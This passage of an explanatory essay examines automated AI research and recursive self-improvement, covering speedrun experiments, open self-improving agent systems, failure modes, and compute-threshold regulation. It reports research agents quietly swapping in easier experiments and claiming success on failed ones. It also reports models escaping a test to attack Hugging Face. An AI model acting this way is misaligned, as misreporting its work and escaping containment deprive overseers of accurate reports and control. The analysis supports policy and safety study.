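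These results are for agents working alone. A person who took over after an agent had done the first $1,000 of work might do better than either working alone, but METR did not test that. The starting code also included some improvements that earlier agents had found, which left fewer for the new agents to find.

### Why the returns fall

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR had offered an explanation for this pattern a few months earlier. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, slowly. A robot picks quickly but can reach only a fraction λ of the apples, those near the ground. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on the robot, and r_H and r_A are how fast each finds apples, then

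apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H).

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose that the robot can reach 30% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as a person for the same money. With $1,000, the robot picks 19% of all the apples on the tree, while a person picks 9.5%. With $10,000, the robot picks all the apples it can reach, 30%, while a person picks 63%. They draw level at about $3,400, which is the robot's expenditure horizon. (These numbers are invented, and were chosen to come out close to METR's.) A second robot of the same height wouldn't help, because it could reach only the same apples. The best plan is to spend the first $1,350 on the robot and everything after that on people.

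The speedrun fits this model in one important respect, which is that people had not run out of ideas when the agents slowed down. The cost of a 1% gain stayed about the same for people while the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. Each of METR's runs used a single model, so the crowding that worries Trammell probably didn't cause the slowdown either. But the estimates of people's costs come from a few recollections and an AI's guesses, and METR doubts that those costs would stay constant for much longer.

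If the model is right, each new generation of AI brings a burst of progress that soon fades, until a more capable generation can make further discoveries. Self-improvement continues only if each generation's discoveries make the next one capable enough to discover even more. In the model, this depends on how many discoveries lie just beyond the current generation's abilities.

Prime Intellect's experiments give some idea of how quickly AI agents are improving. They used another version of the speedrun, in which contestants can change little except the optimiser and its settings, and try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, May 2026) reports that two agents, based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, made about 10,000 runs in two weeks. The Claude agent beat the human record of 2,990 steps by 2%, reaching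 the target in 2,930. The work took about 14,000 chip-hours, worth at least $28,000 at $2 an hour, though Prime Intellect used chips that would otherwise have been idle.

Both agents were good at combining and tuning methods people had already published, and they needed new human entries to keep improving. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent beat the starting point.

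In a later and larger test, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect ran 18 models without internet access. They started at 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. Renting the chips it used would have cost about $3,300. But none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

This looks far better than the 1.5% in METR's study, partly because the model was newer and partly because the task was easier. METR's agents started from code that people had been improving for almost two years, while Prime Intellect's agents started well behind the human record, where many easy improvements remained.

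### Agents that outsiders can run

Some open projects let an agent improve something without a person choosing each step. They differ in what the agent can change.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jeff Clune and colleagues described in 2025, rewrites the code of a coding agent but leaves the underlying language model unchanged. It keeps a collection of earlier versions, picks one, has it edit its own code and tests the result on programming problems. Working versions join the collection, so one that looks mediocre can still be the ancestor of a good one. The changes included better tools for editing files and a way to compare several attempts at a solution.

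Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs by proposing many variants, scoring them automatically and building on the best. Cunningham and Shetty report that it sped up an important program used to train Gemini by 23% and freed 0.7% of Google's computing power through better scheduling. Google kept AlphaEvolve private, but outsiders have written open versions, including OpenEvolve and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve.

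Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, gives an agent a short script that trains a small language model. The agent edits the script, trains for five minutes on one H100 and keeps the edit if the loss falls. In about two days it tried 700 edits and kept around 20, which together cut 11% from the time needed to match GPT-2. Karpathy found that the kept edits also worked on a model with twice as many layers. He said that none of this was groundbreaking research yet, but that he had missed these improvements when tuning the model by hand.

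A fourth system, TTT-Discover, changes an open-weight model's weights by training it further while it works on a single problem. The aim is one excellent answer rather than a model that is better in general.

| System | What it changes | Approximate cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code and tools | $22,000 for one run | Solved 50% of a set of coding problems, up from 20% |
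| ShinkaEvolve | A program for a given problem | 150 attempts | A slightly better packing of 26 circles in a square |
| autoresearch | A training script for a separate small model | $120 of chip time | 11% less time to match GPT-2 |
| TTT-Discover | Model weights, for one problem | A few hundred dollars | Chip software over 15% faster than the best human version |

A university group could afford all of these, but none completes the loop of recursive self-improvement. Better tools help an agent only as far as its underlying model can use them. Autoresearch improves how a model learns, but that model is far too weak to take over the research. Somebody would have to use the discoveries in a training run on the scale of Marin's or larger to produce a better AI researcher.

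Prime Intellect's later test roughly compared the effects of better tools and better models. After 24 hours, Kimi K2.7 had closed 7% of the gap to the human record. The newer Kimi K3 had closed 22% with the same software, and 24% with software that let it build its own research tools. Replacing the model therefore helped much more than replacing the tools, although results varied a lot between runs. The better tools seemed to matter more over several days, as K3 reached 52% with them and 46% without. Claude Opus 5, a closed model, reached a similar 54%, but Claude Fable 5 reached 82%, so an open group that used only open-weight models would have closed much less of the gap than one that used Fable 5.

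Volunteers have also pooled their autoresearch results in a project called autoresearch@home. Their best model had a loss of 0.9372 bits per byte, which is roughly how much information the model lacks about each character of text. In June 2026, Recursive's automated system reached a lower loss of 0.9109, and it matched the volunteers' loss with 1.3 times less training, according to Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*.

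Recursive published the results of those runs for others to build on, but its budget is not small. Amazon's *Recursive signs 410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* describes its cloud contract. Four Recursive employees helped write the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, according to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*. Open research also trains people whom well-funded companies can hire.

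### Why autonomous attempts fail

All these systems work on problems whose solutions a computer can score quickly. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, gave agents more freedom. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas, planned experiments and judged the results, and Claude Code wrote the software and the papers. Three of the four ideas they pursued failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the experiments.

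The agents often replaced a hard experiment with an easier one. In one attempt, they were supposed to combine two complicated methods for planning in a simulated world. When training reached a time limit with 1% of the steps complete, the coding agent switched to a simpler and more familiar method, which no longer tested the idea. Agents also lost track of settings they had chosen earlier and used outdated software they remembered from their own training, even when told to look up the current version.

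Poor judgement made these errors worse. The agents went ahead with one comparison even though their version of the standard method performed 95% below its published results, which made the comparison meaningless. They also tended to report success when an experiment had clearly failed. Trehan and Chopra suspect this comes from training models to please people.

The fourth attempt led to a paper about why one way of detecting attacks on chatbots doesn't work. A conference for papers with AI authors accepted it and 47 others out of 254 submissions. Even in this attempt, people chose among the ideas, stopped failing experiments and toned down the claims.

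Four attempts with models from 2025 can't show how common these failures are today. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) found that agents struggled to reproduce speedrun records even with detailed hints, but a year later agents were setting them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe how Anthropic's agents did better than people at using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and they have published the code. But people gave those agents a clear score to improve, which most research questions lack.

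Prime Intellect still saw some of the same faults in its later test. Weaker models mistook their own programming errors for proof that an idea was bad, or gave up on it after one unlucky run. The strongest models measured how much results varied by chance and retried failed ideas after changing something else. Claude Opus 5 set one of its records by going back to a setting it had already tried.

### Shared logs and secret results

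An open community's main advantage is that members can build on each other's results. The speedrun makes this easy, since every record comes with working code. Prime Intellect also published the notes and logs from its 10,000 runs, including the failures.

Published results are useful only if somebody reads them. Neither of Prime Intellect's agents regularly checked for new human entries during the May experiment. Claude found the method behind its best result only because the company had to restart it, after which it looked at the contest's website again. Codex, the agent based on GPT-5.5, took 74 hours to go from testing one variant of Muon to testing a close relative.

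Duplication is harder to avoid. In the later test, almost every model found the same winning ideas, so a hundred volunteers who each ran an agent separately would mostly repeat one another's work. A shared queue that assigned them different ideas would help, if the agents could come up with enough different ones.

Failed experiments are another source of waste. One speedrun contributor spent 25 hours on a record, about 20 of them on ideas that didn't work. Scientists rarely publish such failures, and Trehan and Chopra point out that models therefore have little chance to learn from them. But readers can trust a log of failures too much. Prime Intellect stresses that a failure applies only to the exact combination of methods tested, and some of the best late gains came from ideas that had failed before.

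Weak results become a bigger problem as agents make ideas cheaper to test. Out of 10,000 useless changes, about 100 would pass a 1% significance test by luck, and about ten would pass the stricter test that Prime Intellect used. Lucky results are easy to catch in the speedrun, because running a claimed record 40 more times costs about $14. A community could not afford to repeat a large training run that many times to check a change, so its most reliable discoveries will tend to be about small models.

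The leading laboratories can use everything the community publishes without giving anything back. Cunningham and colleagues list basic facts the laboratories could safely disclose but mostly don't, such as how fast their algorithms are improving and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Open researchers can't tell which of their ideas a laboratory has already tested, so they may spend months on one that it rejected years ago or already uses.

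Secrecy also makes public contests less informative. METR found that Claude Opus 4.7, when started from a 2024 record, applied later improvements from its training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether they train their models on the speedrun. If they do, an agent's success there would be weaker evidence that it could make discoveries on a problem nobody has worked on.

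## Would open self-improvement be safer or more dangerous?

Laboratories that keep their results secret also control what outsiders learn about the safety of their automated research. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment. If AI improved itself in the open, anyone could check the methods and also use them. The risks also depend on who runs the process. A nonprofit that publishes everything can still stop its own machines, but a network of volunteers might have nobody with the power to stop the process.

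### The case for openness

*Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) argues that closed laboratories already plan to reduce human oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic want AI to do as much of their research as possible, which would eventually leave people to read the results and reports. Piper thinks this is reckless after recent misbehaviour by AI systems, including a large cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts open models. OpenAI's models carried out that attack after escaping from a test. She calls for regulation, but her evidence also supports the case for openness, because it shows that keeping a model inside a company doesn't guarantee control over it.

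In *The World Is Something We Make*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) credits much of the progress in machine learning to researchers who shared their data, code and benchmarks, from digit recognition at Bell Labs in the 1960s to the prediction of protein structures. Sharing them also lets outsiders audit the technology. This history is good evidence that openness helps people find mistakes, but weaker evidence that openness is safe, since a published digit reader could do little harm.

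Published weights let safety researchers examine a model's internal calculations, or test how easily its safeguards fail, without asking a company's permission. If the developer also publishes the training data, as Marin does, researchers can search it for the cause of a fault and repeat the training with that cause removed. A complete public log of training would be especially useful in self-improvement, because a flaw in one model could pass to every model it helps to build.

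Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Kryś and colleagues add that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power. The argument is stronger for self-improving AI than for AI in general, because if only one company had it, that company could pull further ahead with each generation. But publishing weights doesn't give anyone more chips, so a university that can run ten copies of a model still can't compete with a company that can run a million.

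### The case against

Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A company can screen requests to a closed model and shut down the accounts of people who misuse it, but it can do neither with a downloaded copy. Researchers have also found it easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. In September, Anthropic argued for these reasons that Z.ai's open-weight model, GLM-5.3, posed a major risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai can't recall the model.

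Self-improvement makes such a loss of control more serious. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can withdraw the model and stop work on its successors, but if it has published the model, other people may already be using it to build their own successors. Kaplan writes that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because they are still uncertain about alignment (how to make AI reliably act as intended).

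A network without an owner would be the hardest to control. Kryś and colleagues warn that a system in which machines deal directly with one another might have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". They report that people who build decentralised AI recognise this problem but have no clear solution. No training network is that decentralised yet. Pluralis, for example, could have ended its run by switching off its own machines.

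Defenders of open models reply that these models are not the immediate danger. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that current open-weight models aren't intelligent enough to improve themselves and can't work on their own for long enough, and that smaller laboratories lack the compute to use them for this purpose. The post calls for governments to stop frontier development instead. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models, but Kryś and colleagues, who take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad, make a similar point about compute. Running a model at scale takes specialised chips, which are mostly in data centres where governments can intervene. A thousand copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, would need about 19,000 H100s.

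That protection weakens over time, and published work cannot be withdrawn. A model that is too expensive to run as a thousand parallel researchers today may be affordable to run that way in a few years. An open project might also speed up the closed laboratories its supporters fear, since those laboratories can use whatever it publishes.

For now, a shortage of chips makes open self-improvement less dangerous than closed self-improvement, but it also limits how much power open projects can spread. If the shortage eased, open projects would become more useful as a counterweight to closed ones, but also harder to control.

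### Why laws count training compute

Regulators need a way to pick out dangerous models, ideally before anyone finishes training them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) explains that training compute is an appealing measure because it corresponds to performance, though with occasional surprising leaps, and because developers can calculate it in advance. Large clusters are also few and visible. At New Carlisle's ratios, the 29,000 H100s needed for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would cost about $1.5 billion and draw about 45 megawatts.

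California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and all three states' laws focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which developers of general-purpose models have extra duties.

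Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) also proposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only for developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI set the figure low partly because algorithms will keep improving.

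| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | H100s to reach it in 100 days | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | 10^26 | 29,000 | Duties on safety plans and incident reports |
| EU AI Act, in force | 10^25 | 2,900 | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25, plus a revenue or spending test | 2,900 | Risk reports and independent evaluation |
| MIRI's proposal | 10^24 | 290 | A ban |

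Open projects are still below the thresholds in force, though MIRI's ban would have stopped Marin's largest run.

SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

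In the December statement reported by IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules and could miss other capable models. Much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, so the size of a training run is a poorer guide to capability than people expected. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, though it can't see their figures.

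Lowering the threshold helps only for a limited time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP will take about 10^25 after two years, or after one year if it falls tenfold. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, since ordinary developers keep buying faster chips. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The forecast predates Anthropic's disclosure of how little compute its models used, so the true number may be lower. Even so, regulators could end up examining many unremarkable models while missing a few efficient and dangerous ones.

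### Decentralised training and the law

Compute rules work best when one developer trains a model in a few large, easily recognised buildings. Decentralised training spreads out both the hardware and the responsibility, which Kryś and colleagues expect will make large runs harder to detect and make it less clear whom a regulator should hold to account. They also think work on monitoring is progressing too slowly.

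The compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think these fears are overstated. In Transformer's article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they say that only about a dozen companies own data centres with enough compute for a frontier model, even if they spread the work over many sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know who rents large amounts of compute. The article adds that reinforcement learning could change this, since it needs fewer large facilities and cables.

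Heim and Pilz are right about the frontier, but their argument is weaker against a rule with a low threshold. The training run over the internet that Epoch AI thinks is technically possible would exceed the EU's threshold. Anthropic's proposal would probably exempt that run, because a network of volunteers has little revenue and doesn't pay for the chips its members lend. The exemption spares small projects a heavy burden, which is reasonable as long as they stay far behind the leaders.

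Some controls don't depend on finding a responsible developer. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain. Kryś and colleagues suggest paying more attention to fast memory and the equipment that connects chips, since decentralised methods reduce the need for communication but not for compute.

### Rules about capability, research compute or speed

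A capability threshold would apply to any model that could do certain dangerous things, however little compute it took to train, so developers could not avoid it by using more efficient algorithms. Anthropic's framework suggests adding one as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. But a developer would learn whether the threshold applied only after training and testing the model. An open-weight model would have to be tested before release, because downloaded copies could not be recalled if it later proved dangerous.

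OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that companies could check during development. Each laboratory would promise not to go beyond a set limit on pretraining loss, or on another measure, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In his reply, Kaplan points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would have missed o3's advantage over GPT-4.5.

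Another approach is to limit all the compute a company uses for research, including experiments that training thresholds don't cover. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their chips and that independent auditors check the figures. They would also cap the share that goes to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year would be enough by itself, and would use the time to prepare stronger rules.

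The size of the delay is plausible. Their example company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, so a 15% cap would cut that compute to less than a quarter of its former level. If the company's total compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, the cap would set its research compute back by about a year. Under Greenblatt's formula, research would run at about half its former speed, or slower if the cap also reduced the number of AI researchers.

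It is hard to decide what a limit on capabilities research should cover. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would include everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one that allows safety research and serving customers, but would count doubtful cases as capabilities work so that companies can't escape the limit by renaming their projects.

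A California bill introduced in December 2026, SB 27, would put a similar cap into law from April 2027. The cap would count training, experiments and AI agents that do research. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues strongly support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

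SB 27 would also slow the feedback loop directly by making developers wait before using a new model for AI research. If each generation takes three months to build and needs the one before it, a two-month wait would reduce the number of generations a company can complete from four a year to 2.4. The company could still sell the new model to customers during the wait.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider how fast AI is accelerating research. A limit on speed would address the danger more directly than a limit on chips, but speed is hard to measure. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration was so wide that a developer near a twofold limit could choose assumptions that put it above or below the limit.

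### A shared laboratory under supervision

Plan A, a proposal by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, takes a middle course. As backslashN explains it, the plan would make algorithmic progress public and rely on governments to monitor every cluster large enough to use that progress dangerously. Their later *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) describes Plan A as an international effort to control when AI reaches given levels of capability.

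Anthropic's disclosure makes this harder, because the same public algorithms would work on smaller clusters than the plan assumed. One commenter on backslashN's post concludes that the slowdown couldn't last as long. Vladimir Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so an equally good model would still need 10^26 FLOP. A cluster that could do that much computation in 100 days would be large enough to monitor.

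A publicly funded laboratory could keep more of its work private than Plan A would allow. It could publish its safety findings and most of its experiments, and let outside researchers study the weights on its own machines without releasing them. Outsiders would get much of the scrutiny that Recht values, and the laboratory could still stop a run or withdraw a model. But outsiders would not be free to copy and modify the system, a freedom that protects users of open models from whoever controls the original.

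Seger's worry about power would also remain, because control would pass from a company to the governments that funded the laboratory. Several countries could share the right to approve or halt experiments. Letting any one of them stop the work would favour caution, while letting any one of them continue it would make the work almost impossible to stop.

The laboratory would also need to work on systems near the frontier. Even with enough chips, it would lack the unpublished methods that make Anthropic's training so efficient. If private companies reached self-improvement first, even a well-supervised public laboratory would be studying older systems while the riskiest research continued elsewhere. It would therefore need either the companies' participation or rules that slowed them down.
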